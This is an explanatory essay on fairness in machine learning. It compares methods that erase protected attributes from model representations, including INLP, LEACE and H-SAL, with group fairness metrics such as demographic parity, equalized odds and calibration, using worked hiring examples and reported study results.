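# Removing Protected Attributes from Representations and the Conflicts between Group Fairness Definitions

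## What is being debiased and what is being measured

Employers, lenders and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a follow-up scan. These models learn from records of past cases, which often reflect unequal treatment or circumstances, so their decisions can disadvantage some groups more than others. Researchers who study this problem compare groups defined by a *protected attribute*, such as sex or race.

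Some researchers edit a model's internal representations until other software can no longer recover the protected attribute from them. Others leave the representations alone and measure how many people in each group the system selects, how many it wrongly turns away, and how reliable its scores are. Both kinds of work use the word "fairness", but success in one does not necessarily bring success in the other.

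### One application, from text to decision

In a hiring system, for example, software splits a résumé into short pieces of text, turns the pieces into numbers and passes them through a neural network. The network produces a *representation* X, a vector of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that encodes the résumé. A scoring step then reduces X to one number, which the employer reads as the probability that the applicant is qualified. In the simplest case, this score is a weighted sum of the entries of X, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Applicants who score above a threshold get an interview (Ŷ = 1) and the rest do not (Ŷ = 0). Z is the applicant's protected attribute, and Y is the true outcome, here whether the applicant really is qualified.

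*Concept erasure* transforms the representation X so that some class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen attribute from it, with the aim of leaving the rest of X unchanged. Fairness metrics apply at the end of the chain, where they compare Ŷ, or sometimes the score, with Z and usually also with Y. The scoring weights and the threshold lie in between, and someone still has to choose both after the erasure.

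### Why deleting the column is not enough

A simpler remedy is to delete the field that records sex or race before the model receives the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It fails because other features, called *proxies*, correlate with the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples: a first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through many small clues together.

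Each clue can be weak if there are many of them. Suppose that a file contains 25 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and that each is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Any one of them identifies a person's group correctly only 60% of the time, but a majority vote is right about 85% of the time with all 25 facts and about 98% with 101 such facts. A model with access to hundreds of features can therefore infer group membership after the column that records it has been deleted. If group membership helped to predict outcomes in the training data, ordinary training will tend to make the model use those features as a substitute, whether or not anyone intended it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) called this redundant encoding and cited redlining as a well-known form of it, in which a lender discriminates by race without asking about it, by refusing whole neighbourhoods.

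Language models have made the problem worse because they pick up cultural cues that a hand-built filter would miss. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each, differing only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They chose these details to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Language models guessed ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the languages alone were nearly enough to identify ethnicity, and its score fell from 0.972 to 0.130 when the researchers removed those as well. Gender was identifiable from hobbies and activities.

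These figures probably overstate what a model could recover from an average real résumé, because Tan and colleagues deliberately drew their markers from common stereotypes. They also left out every job that required a particular language, though real hiring includes such jobs. When a job requires Mandarin, the line that reveals ethnicity is also a qualification, and redacting it removes something the employer has reason to know. Erasure is partly a response to this difficulty, because it targets the information about Z wherever it appears in X and leaves the text of the résumé intact.

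### Two thousand applicants

The metrics are easiest to define with an example. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 are qualified in group A and 300 in group B. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, so the base rates here are 50% and 30%. Such a gap could come from unequal schooling, past exclusion or a biased measure of "qualified". The cause matters, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

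Suppose the model's score takes only four values. In group A, 250 applicants score 0.9, 250 score 0.7 and 500 score 0.2. In group B, 70 score 0.9, 210 score 0.7, 180 score 0.2 and 540 score 0.1. The employer sets the threshold at 0.5, so it interviews everyone who scores 0.7 or 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: qualified, out of all applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
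| Selection rate: selected, out of all applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
| True-positive rate: selected, out of the qualified | 400 of 500 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| False-positive rate: selected, out of the unqualified | 100 of 500 (20%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Qualified, out of the selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 210 of 280 (75%) |

In group A, the number of applicants selected happens to equal the number qualified, but 100 of those selected are unqualified, and 100 qualified applicants do not get an interview.

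### The definitions

*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B)

The employer fails it, at 50% against 28%. Y does not appear in the formula, so the result does not depend on who is qualified.

Real systems almost never select groups at exactly equal rates, so evaluators have to choose how to measure the gap. The *disparate impact ratio* divides the lower selection rate by the higher, here 0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56. This ratio is usually compared with 0.8, after the "four-fifths rule" for employee selection in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), though a low ratio is only evidence of disparate impact in the legal sense, not proof. The alternative is to take the difference between the two rates, here 22 percentage points.

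The ratio and difference between two groups' selection rates can disagree sharply when the rates are low. Rates of 4% and 2% differ by only 2 points, but their ratio is 0.5, so a member of the favoured group is twice as likely to be selected. Rates of 52% and 50% also differ by 2 points, but their ratio is 0.96. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) showed that one minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, a limit on the ratio also limits the difference, but a limit on the difference barely limits the ratio. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five teams that had trained models with one of these measures why they chose it. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers did.

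The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on which outcome is counted. If we count rejections instead of selections, the rates of 4% and 2% become 96% and 98%, and the ratio changes from 0.5 to about 0.98, while the difference is still 2 points. Anyone who reports a ratio should say which outcome it counts, and preferably give both rates too.

*Equalized odds* brings in the true outcome. It requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates:

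P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The selection rate should be the same across groups among qualified applicants, and also among unqualified applicants. The employer fails both conditions. It interviews 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 70% from group B, and 20% of unqualified applicants from group A and 10% from group B. Some researchers check only the first condition, equal true-positive rates, which they call *equal opportunity*.

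*Predictive parity* reverses the conditioning. It starts from the people the system selected and requires that the same share of them turn out to be qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Z = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Z = B)

Here the shares are 80% and 75%, so an interviewer who learned to expect slightly less of candidates from group B would be right on average.

*Calibration within groups* applies to the score, S, before the threshold cuts it into a yes or a no:

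P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = z) = s, for every score s and every group z

Calibration requires a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being qualified, whoever receives it. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes this as the idea that a predicted probability should have the same meaning in different subpopulations. Suppose that the employer's score is calibrated. Then 90% of the people with a 0.9 are qualified in each group, which is 225 of 250 in group A and 63 of 70 in group B. The other scores work out in the same way and add up to the totals in the table. So a score can be perfectly calibrated in both groups while decisions based on it fail predictive parity. This happens because the mix of scores above the threshold differs between the groups, with half of the selected applicants in group A having a 0.9 but only a quarter of those in group B.

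The technical literature sorts these definitions into three families, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists as independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence is demographic parity, Ŷ ⊥ Z, where ⊥ means that knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. Separation is equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y. Sufficiency, Y ⊥ Z | Ŷ, covers predictive parity and calibration within groups. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency is somewhat stricter than predictive parity because it also requires the share of qualified people among those rejected to be the same in each group, as *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) notes. In the example, these shares are 20% and 12.5%. When base rates differ, no system can satisfy all three.

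All of these metrics compare one group with another, and none measures how well the system works overall. An employer who rejects everybody satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, distinguish research that enforces parity between groups from research that seeks the best achievable performance for each group, and note that researchers often don't state which goal they are pursuing. The distinction matters a great deal in medical diagnosis, because nobody benefits from a test that has become equally bad for everyone.

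### A property of the representation and a property of the decision

Erasure has its own standard of success, and it looks quite unlike the formulas above. The most common one is *linear guardedness*. A representation has this property when no linear predictor, meaning a weighted sum of the entries of X plus a constant, can guess Z better than a constant guess does under any convex loss (a broad family of standard ways to penalise errors). He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, state the equivalent condition, which is easier to picture. The average representation must be the same in both groups:

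E[X | Z = A] = E[X | Z = B]

X can still contain information about Z when its group averages are equal. Suppose one entry of X is always 0 in group A and is −1 or +1, equally often, in group B. Both averages are 0, so the entry does not help a linear predictor, but its square is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, which identifies the group every time. He et al. therefore also test their erased representations against nonlinear predictors.

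The condition does not involve Y, Ŷ or a threshold, whereas the fairness metrics can change completely while X stays the same. For example, if the employer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, only applicants with a score of 0.9 get an interview. The employer then selects 250 people from group A and 70 from group B, and the disparate impact ratio drops from 0.56 to 0.28. The true-positive rates fall to 45% for group A and 21% for group B. Predictive parity, which failed before, now holds exactly, because 90% of those selected in each group are qualified.

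If X held no information about Z, linear or otherwise, then no decision computed from X alone could depend on Z, and selection rates would be equal across groups at any threshold. This would satisfy demographic parity, which Jones and colleagues recall was the original purpose of this kind of work. But linear guardedness is a weaker condition than independence, and demographic parity is only one of the fairness definitions.

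Researchers still hoped for a more general link between removing protected attributes from representations and making predictions fairer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested for one in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. They trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of tweets and to identify people's professions, and applied a range of debiasing methods. For each method, they measured how well an attacker could recover the protected attribute from the representation and how much true-positive rates differed between groups. They found no correlation between the two. One of the methods they compared deliberately feeds demographic information into the model to make its predictions fairer.

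That study used text classifiers from before the current generation of language models, and later results are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that some studies of fine-tuned language models found little or no correlation between bias inside the model and bias in its output, while others found a stronger association when users adapt the model through prompts. Most of this work concerned generated text rather than decisions about people. This leaves open whether removing the attribute inside the model makes its decisions fair, and by which of these definitions.

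## The case for removing the protected attribute from the representation

The argument for erasure starts by dividing the work between two parties. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party, such as a regulator, that converts each person's record into a new representation with no information about group membership. A vendor then builds whatever classifier it likes on that representation. The vendor can pursue accuracy or profit and ignore fairness, because on this view any ordinary classification algorithm becomes fair when it runs on the cleaned representation. Zemel and colleagues measured group fairness by demographic parity, though they also wanted similar people to receive similar treatment.

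Later papers kept this setup. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, considered third parties whose objectives the data owner does not know. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) quantifies what the decision-maker loses by not having full access to the protected attribute, and calls this loss the "cost of mistrust". In the hiring example, the impartial party might be a firm that sells résumé-reading software to hundreds of employers. It can't inspect every employer's scoring rule, but it can edit the vectors before it sends them out.

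### The data processing argument

Write X′ for the edited representation, and suppose that it is fully independent of Z. This means that for any region of the vector space, the same share of each group falls inside it. An employer applies some rule to X′ to reach a decision Ŷ. Let R be the set of vectors that earn an interview under that rule. Then, for every group z:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) = P(X′ ∈ R | Z = z)

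P(X′ ∈ R | Z = z) = P(X′ ∈ R)

The first line holds because the decision depends only on X′, and the second because X′ is independent of Z. The final expression doesn't contain z, so every group has the same selection rate. The proof holds for any decision rule based only on X′, whether it is a weighted sum or a deep neural network.

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory by which no computation on X′ can add information about Z. Formally, I(Ŷ; Z) ≤ I(X′; Z), where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Privacy researchers also want this independence. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) notes that they call it perfect privacy, while fairness researchers call it a zero demographic parity gap.

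In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) oppose erasure and argue that independence is the wrong goal, but they accept the proof and state the same result as their first proposition. They add that the result holds only if neither the classifier nor the threshold uses the protected attribute. An employer loses the guarantee by setting a different threshold for each group or by adding a postcode to the edited vector.

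Exact independence is an ideal, so it matters what happens when a little information remains. The data processing inequality doesn't settle this, because a limit on information is not yet a limit on the gap in selection rates. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), Gupta and colleagues made this point and supplied the missing link. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) gives their result in this form:

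I(X′; Z) ≥ ψ(Δ)

Δ is the gap in selection rates, and ψ is a function that rises with Δ. Low mutual information therefore guarantees a small gap for every downstream classifier and task, but the mutual information has to be very low. If an employer selects 56% of one group and 44% of an equally large one, the decision carries only about 0.01 bits about group membership, out of a possible 1 bit, so a representation that retains that little information can still support a 12-point gap.

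### Edit once, reuse often

Many organisations get their representations from a large pretrained model that they cannot afford to retrain or can access only through an interface that returns vectors. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) stress that concept erasure suits this situation because it leaves the model frozen and transforms only its output. It also does not require choosing a downstream task in advance. For example, a firm could remove religion from the representations of online comments and then use the result to train a toxicity filter or some other model.

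Erasure also lets the decision-maker process new applicants without knowing their protected attribute. Fitting the eraser requires examples whose group is known, but the fitted eraser is a fixed function of X, so it works on applicants who haven't stated their sex or race. A method that sets a separate threshold for each group needs Z for every applicant. Employers often don't have Z, because applicants decline to give it or privacy rules discourage collecting it.

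### From prototypes to projections

Zemel and colleagues' method replaces each record with a set of probabilities over *prototypes*, a limited number of typical points whose positions the system learns. The closer a record is to a prototype, the higher that prototype's probability. Training minimises a weighted sum of the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing the original record, and the error in predicting the outcome. The developer chooses the weights, which determine the trade-off between independence and accuracy, but the method doesn't guarantee either.

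The geometric approach came from work on word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. Differences between these vectors often capture relationships, so subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that an embedding trained on Google News also produced the analogy in its title. The paper warned that a search engine using such vectors could rank a computer science student's web page higher if the name on it were John rather than Mary.

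Much of this gender information lay in a few directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated from pairs such as "she" and "he". They removed those directions from gender-neutral words such as "nurse" and left them in words such as "father", where gender is part of the meaning. The method was weak because it depended on the choice of directions, and Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that the remaining dimensions still held a great deal of gender information.

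Adversarial training doesn't require choosing directions by hand. An encoder network produces the representation, an adversary network learns to predict Z from it, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail. Madras and colleagues showed that the adversary's objective should depend on the desired fairness definition, and gave versions for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. However, these systems are hard to train, and the adversary's failure is weak evidence that Z has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that a newly trained classifier with the same architecture could often still recover the attribute.

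Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined the two ideas in iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They trained a linear classifier to predict Z, removed the direction it used, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier succeeded. In one test they used 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier told the two genders apart perfectly at the start, and after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85%. They cautioned that a classifier that cannot use Z does not in general satisfy equalized odds or equal opportunity, although in their experiments these fairness measures tended to improve as Z was removed.

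Thirty-five deletions can damage a representation, so later methods aimed to delete less. In 2022 several of the researchers behind INLP introduced RLACE, which frames erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a projection, and the other chooses the linear classifier that best recovers the attribute afterwards. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues showed that a single projection, which removed the direction from one group's average vector to the other's, hid gender about as well as INLP's many rounds. It also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did.

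### LEACE, step by step

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved why one projection is enough for two groups, and found the smallest edit that does the job. The name is short for "least-squares concept erasure", and the method is a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is a *whitening* matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. It rescales and rotates the data so that every feature has variance 1 and no two are correlated. W⁺ reverses this. P is the projection onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with Z. With two groups there is only one such direction, from one group's average to the other's.

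The calculation for one applicant goes as follows:

1. Subtract the overall average from x and whiten the result.
2. Find the part of this vector that lies along the direction that covaries with Z.
3. Unwhiten that part, which returns it to the original units, and subtract it from x.

Suppose two equally large groups have average representations (2, 1) and (0, 1). The overall average is (1, 1), and the group averages differ only in the first coordinate. Let the two coordinates be uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. An applicant at (5, 2) differs from the overall average by (4, 1). Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (2, 1). The part along the group direction is (2, 0), and unwhitening turns it into (4, 0). Subtracting this from (5, 2) leaves (1, 2).

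The same steps move an applicant at (−3, 0) to (1, 0). Every first coordinate becomes 1, and every second coordinate stays the same. Both groups now have the average (1, 1).

If the first coordinate also reflects years of experience, LEACE erases differences in experience within each group along with the difference between the groups, a loss that the averages don't show. This happens partly because LEACE doesn't use the label at decision time, and the point (5, 2) alone doesn't reveal which group's average to correct for. Belrose and colleagues derived another version, Oracle LEACE, for cases where the label is available. In this example, it would subtract 1 from the first coordinate of everyone in the first group and add 1 for everyone in the second. An applicant from the first group at (5, 2) would move only to (4, 2), and the differences within each group would remain.

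When features are correlated, LEACE can preserve some of the information it would otherwise delete. If the averages and variances stay the same but the two coordinates have a covariance of 1, the second coordinate helps predict the first, and its average is still the same in both groups. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction from the second, which here is the second coordinate itself. The applicant at (5, 2) therefore moves to (2, 2) instead of (1, 2). The average squared change is 3, compared with 4 if every first coordinate were set to 1.

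Both edits move points horizontally. Setting the first coordinate to 1 moves them onto a vertical line, at a right angle to the movement, which makes it an orthogonal projection. LEACE is an *oblique* projection because it moves them onto the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. Earlier researchers had assumed that erasers should be orthogonal, since an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line. Belrose and colleagues pointed out that erasure fixes only the direction to delete, so researchers can choose a better line.

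### Why equal averages stop every linear predictor

Belrose and colleagues also proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal group averages. The core of the proof is short.

Start with equal averages. Take any linear predictor b + w·X and any convex loss L. Within group z:

E[L(b + w·X, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + w·E[X | Z = z], z) = L(b + w·E[X], z)

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The equality uses the assumption that the group's average is the overall average. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that always outputs b + w·E[X]. This holds in every group, so this constant predictor does at least as well as the linear predictor in each one.

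For the converse, it is enough to look at one convex loss, the log loss used in logistic regression. Code the groups as 0 and 1, and let q be the share of people with Z = 1. The best constant guess is the probability q. If no linear predictor improves on it, then a small change in w cannot reduce the loss, so the slope with respect to w must be zero:

E[(q − Z)X] = 0

Since E[ZX] equals q·E[X | Z = 1], this gives E[X | Z = 1] = E[X]. The average of X in the group coded 1 equals the overall average, so the other group's average does too.

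Two more conditions are equivalent to these. One is that no entry of X covaries with Z, which is why LEACE can work from covariances alone and needs no repeated training. The other is that every linear predictor, whatever its target, has the same average output in each group. This is a kind of demographic parity for average scores, but a threshold can still turn equal averages into unequal selection rates.

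Many linear edits satisfy the theorem's condition, including the 2022 method that removes the difference between group averages. LEACE changes the representation least on average among these edits, and this holds for a whole family of distance measures.

Neural networks are not linear predictors, so the case for using LEACE inside them needs a further premise, that networks largely encode concepts as directions in their internal vectors. If so, linear erasure might remove most of the information about a concept that a network uses. Belrose and colleagues cite interpretability research suggesting that the premise is true. They tested it by erasing parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what the next layer receives. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose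 from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The result supports the premise for grammar, but it doesn't show how networks use gender or race.

### Bias in Bios

Researchers often test erasers on Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It consists of short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and a binary gender. A classifier predicts the profession from the text, as a recruiter's software might. Researchers then check whether it identifies the profession correctly as often for women as for men in the same profession.

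Researchers usually measure the gap between women's and men's true-positive rates in each profession, then combine the gaps into a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

Belrose and colleagues represented each biography with a vector from the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and erased gender with LEACE. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in each profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

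When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, so erasure had cut it by about 20% instead of 58%. The 20% figure is more relevant to the division of labour that Zemel and colleagues proposed, because a vendor who receives an edited representation will train a new classifier on it.

The data processing argument guarantees equal selection rates, but it doesn't cover true-positive rates, which the Bias in Bios test measures. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that gender can be unpredictable across the whole dataset yet predictable among nurses alone. So in their experiments they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

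### The price of full independence

The data processing argument assumes full independence, which is easy to reach if nothing else matters. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) points out that replacing every record with random numbers satisfies demographic parity perfectly but leaves a useless representation. The interesting quantity is therefore how much of X an eraser can preserve while still achieving independence.

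*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound. If X′ contains no information about Z, then

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once we know the group. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any three quantities:

I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z) − I(X′; Z | X)

The first term on the right is zero because erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the eraser takes only X as input, so once we know X, X′ gives no further information about Z. The remaining middle term is the information that X′ carries about X within a group, and it can't exceed H(X | Z).

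The paper assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each occurring in only one group, so that X always reveals Z. The bound H(X | Z) then equals H(X) minus H(Z), and the unavoidable loss is the information in the group label. For two groups that is at most one bit, however much information the representation holds. This gives some support to erasure, since it shows that independence doesn't have to destroy much information.

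Reaching the bound is harder. The paper's simplest example has four vectors, x₁ and x₂ in one group and x₃ and x₄ in the other. If the two vectors in each group are equally likely, the eraser can give x₁ and x₃ one code and x₂ and x₄ another. The code is independent of the group and keeps one of the original two bits. This reaches the bound because the probabilities in one group are a rearrangement of those in the other. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to merge or randomise vectors within a group and falls short of the bound.

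The number of bits a code retains also doesn't measure how useful it is. Suppose that x₁ and x₄ are qualified applicants and x₂ and x₃ are unqualified. The code above then groups the qualified applicants from each group with the unqualified applicants from the other. It retains as much information as the theorem allows, yet an employer who sees only the code can't tell who is qualified. Pairing x₁ with x₄ would be just as independent of the group and far more useful, but choosing that pairing requires knowing something about the task, and erasure was attractive because it didn't require such knowledge.

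In experiments with artificial data, the erasers derived in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reached the bound when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE kept more of the original information but left the attribute recoverable, while two nonlinear erasers removed the attribute along with much of the other information. The paper also tests its method on real online comments, erasing religion from their OpenAI text embeddings before classifying toxicity. Among the methods compared, it gave the best balance of demographic parity and accuracy. On real data, though, it has to estimate each group's distribution of vectors from a finite sample, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer strictly applies.

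### Erasing without attribute labels

All of these methods need training examples labelled with Z, which many organisations don't have. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried using what people write about themselves instead. Their data came from four Stack Exchange communities, where users answer questions and often fill in an "About me" page. The task was to predict whether other users would find an answer helpful.

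The H-SAL method adapts an earlier eraser called SAL, which deletes the directions in X that covary most strongly with the attribute labels. H-SAL instead converts each "About me" text into a vector and deletes the 50 directions in X that covary most with those vectors. A profile may mention a city, a job title or a native language, so a single edit could reduce several kinds of bias.

Shao and colleagues checked the results against five attributes: gender (inferred from users' names), country, groups of similar display names, reputation on the site and level of engagement. Only some of these are usually considered protected attributes. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three language models. The gap is again a difference in true-positive rates, in percentage points, and covers both helpful and unhelpful answers.

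| Attribute and community | Gap: no erasure | Gap: SAL, with labels | Gap: H-SAL, without labels | Accuracy: no erasure | Accuracy: H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 57.1% |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6% | 61.7% |
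| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% | 54.3% |

H-SAL often matches SAL and sometimes beats it, even though it never sees the attribute. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label such as country is a coarse summary, while a profile contains many finer cues. But H-SAL also deletes more directions than SAL in this comparison, and it usually lowers accuracy more. Half of the answers count as helpful, so guessing would score 50%, and the fall from 61.0% to 57.1% for country in the Mathematics community removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Deleting 50 random directions changed most of the gaps only slightly, so the improvement for country and reputation depends on which directions are deleted.

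The results for gender are much weaker. On Super User, where the original gap was largest, H-SAL reduced it by only about a tenth, and on Stack Overflow the gap was negligible at first but grew. The method can remove information about Z from X only to the extent that profiles also reveal it, and people may say more about their country or career than about their gender. Shao and colleagues needed labels to measure the gaps, so an organisation without any couldn't tell how the method had changed its own gap.

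## The case for equal selection rates: demographic parity and disparate impact law

Shao and colleagues had to compare the system's decisions across groups to find out whether erasure had helped. Some researchers think fairness work should start with that comparison. They care first about how many people in each group get the interview, the loan or the hospital appointment, and they regard the way a model encodes sex or race as an engineering detail. US courts have examined employers' decisions in a similar way since 1971, although the legal doctrine they developed, *disparate impact*, differs from demographic parity.

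### Why judge a system by whom it selects

Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare decisions with the true outcome Y, so they are only as reliable as the record of Y. Employers rarely have a direct record of who was qualified, so they rely on performance reviews, promotions and earlier hiring decisions by managers who may have been biased.

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 qualified applicants among 1,000, but the data wrongly label 200 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. Measured against the labels, it makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. But it rejects 40% of the qualified people in group B and none of those in group A. An auditor can calculate the ratio of selection rates, 0.6, without knowing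 that the labels are wrong. The ratio would be the same if the labels were right, however, so it gives the auditor a reason to investigate but does not prove bias.

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented bias in a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They proposed using a better label, which is preferable to imposing equal selection rates whenever such a label exists.

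Selection rates are also much easier to measure than error rates. Calculating a true-positive rate requires knowing how many rejected applicants were qualified, but an employer learns only how the people it hires perform. A selection rate requires only each applicant's group and the decision, so an outside auditor can calculate it without access to the model, its training data or applicants' later job performance. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 relied on this kind of audit. It required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection rates and their ratios by sex and by race, but it set no minimum ratio.

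There is also a moral argument for equal selection rates. A rejected applicant loses the same job whether the cause was a prejudiced manager, a proxy in the data or a badly chosen threshold. Erasure addresses one possible cause, while comparing selection rates measures the combined effect of all of them. That effect can be large when hundreds of employers use the same screening software, because they may all reject an applicant it scores badly.

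### What equal rates cost

The most common objection is that a perfect classifier can fail demographic parity when base rates differ. In the original example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, so a perfect classifier would select group B at 0.6 times the rate of group A. Hardt, Price and Srebro raised this problem in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect classifier always satisfies.

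Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the base rates measure. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) contrasts two assumptions. The first is that the data faithfully describe people's abilities, and the second is that the groups are essentially equal and any difference in the data comes from biased measurement or unequal treatment. Demographic parity makes sense under the second assumption and is hard to defend under the first. The data can't show which assumption is true because they record only the measurements, but outside evidence sometimes can. For example, breast cancer is known to be far more common in women than in men, and few people would argue that doctors should order biopsies for both at the same rate. The case for demographic parity is stronger when the data are performance ratings that depend on a manager's opinion,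 which may be biased.

A related objection is that equal rates make decisions less accurate. To interview 390 people from each group without changing the total, the employer in the example would need *group-specific thresholds*. It would interview everyone in group A who scored 0.9 and draw lots to choose 140 of the 250 who scored 0.7. In group B, it would interview everyone who scored 0.9 or 0.7 and draw lots to choose 110 of the 180 who scored 0.2.

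| | One threshold | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed, group A | 500 | 390 |
| Interviewed, group B | 280 | 390 |
| Qualified people interviewed, group A | 400 | 323 |
| Qualified people interviewed, group B | 210 | 232 |
| Qualified people interviewed, total | 610 | 555 |

In effect, the employer replaces 110 people who each have a 70% chance of being qualified with 110 who each have a 20% chance, and so interviews 55 fewer qualified people. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 would take only 67 replacements, and the employer would interview about 34 fewer qualified people.

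Defenders of parity reply that this calculation assumes the scores are accurate. If biased labels made people in group B look less qualified than they were, some of the calculated loss isn't real. Defenders can also cite *Model Multiplicity* (2022), in which Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued that developers can often find several models with about the same accuracy that treat individuals and groups differently. An employer may therefore be able to narrow the gap with little or no loss of accuracy by choosing among them, though this usually won't close a gap as wide as the one between 50% and 28%.

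Equal selection rates also don't determine which members of each group are selected. The employer could interview the best 390 people in group A and a random 390 from group B. This would satisfy demographic parity, but only about 117 of the interviewees from group B would be qualified, compared with 323 from group A. *Fairness Through Awareness* described a malicious version, in which an employer deliberately picks weak candidates from one group and later cites their failure as a reason not to hire from that group.

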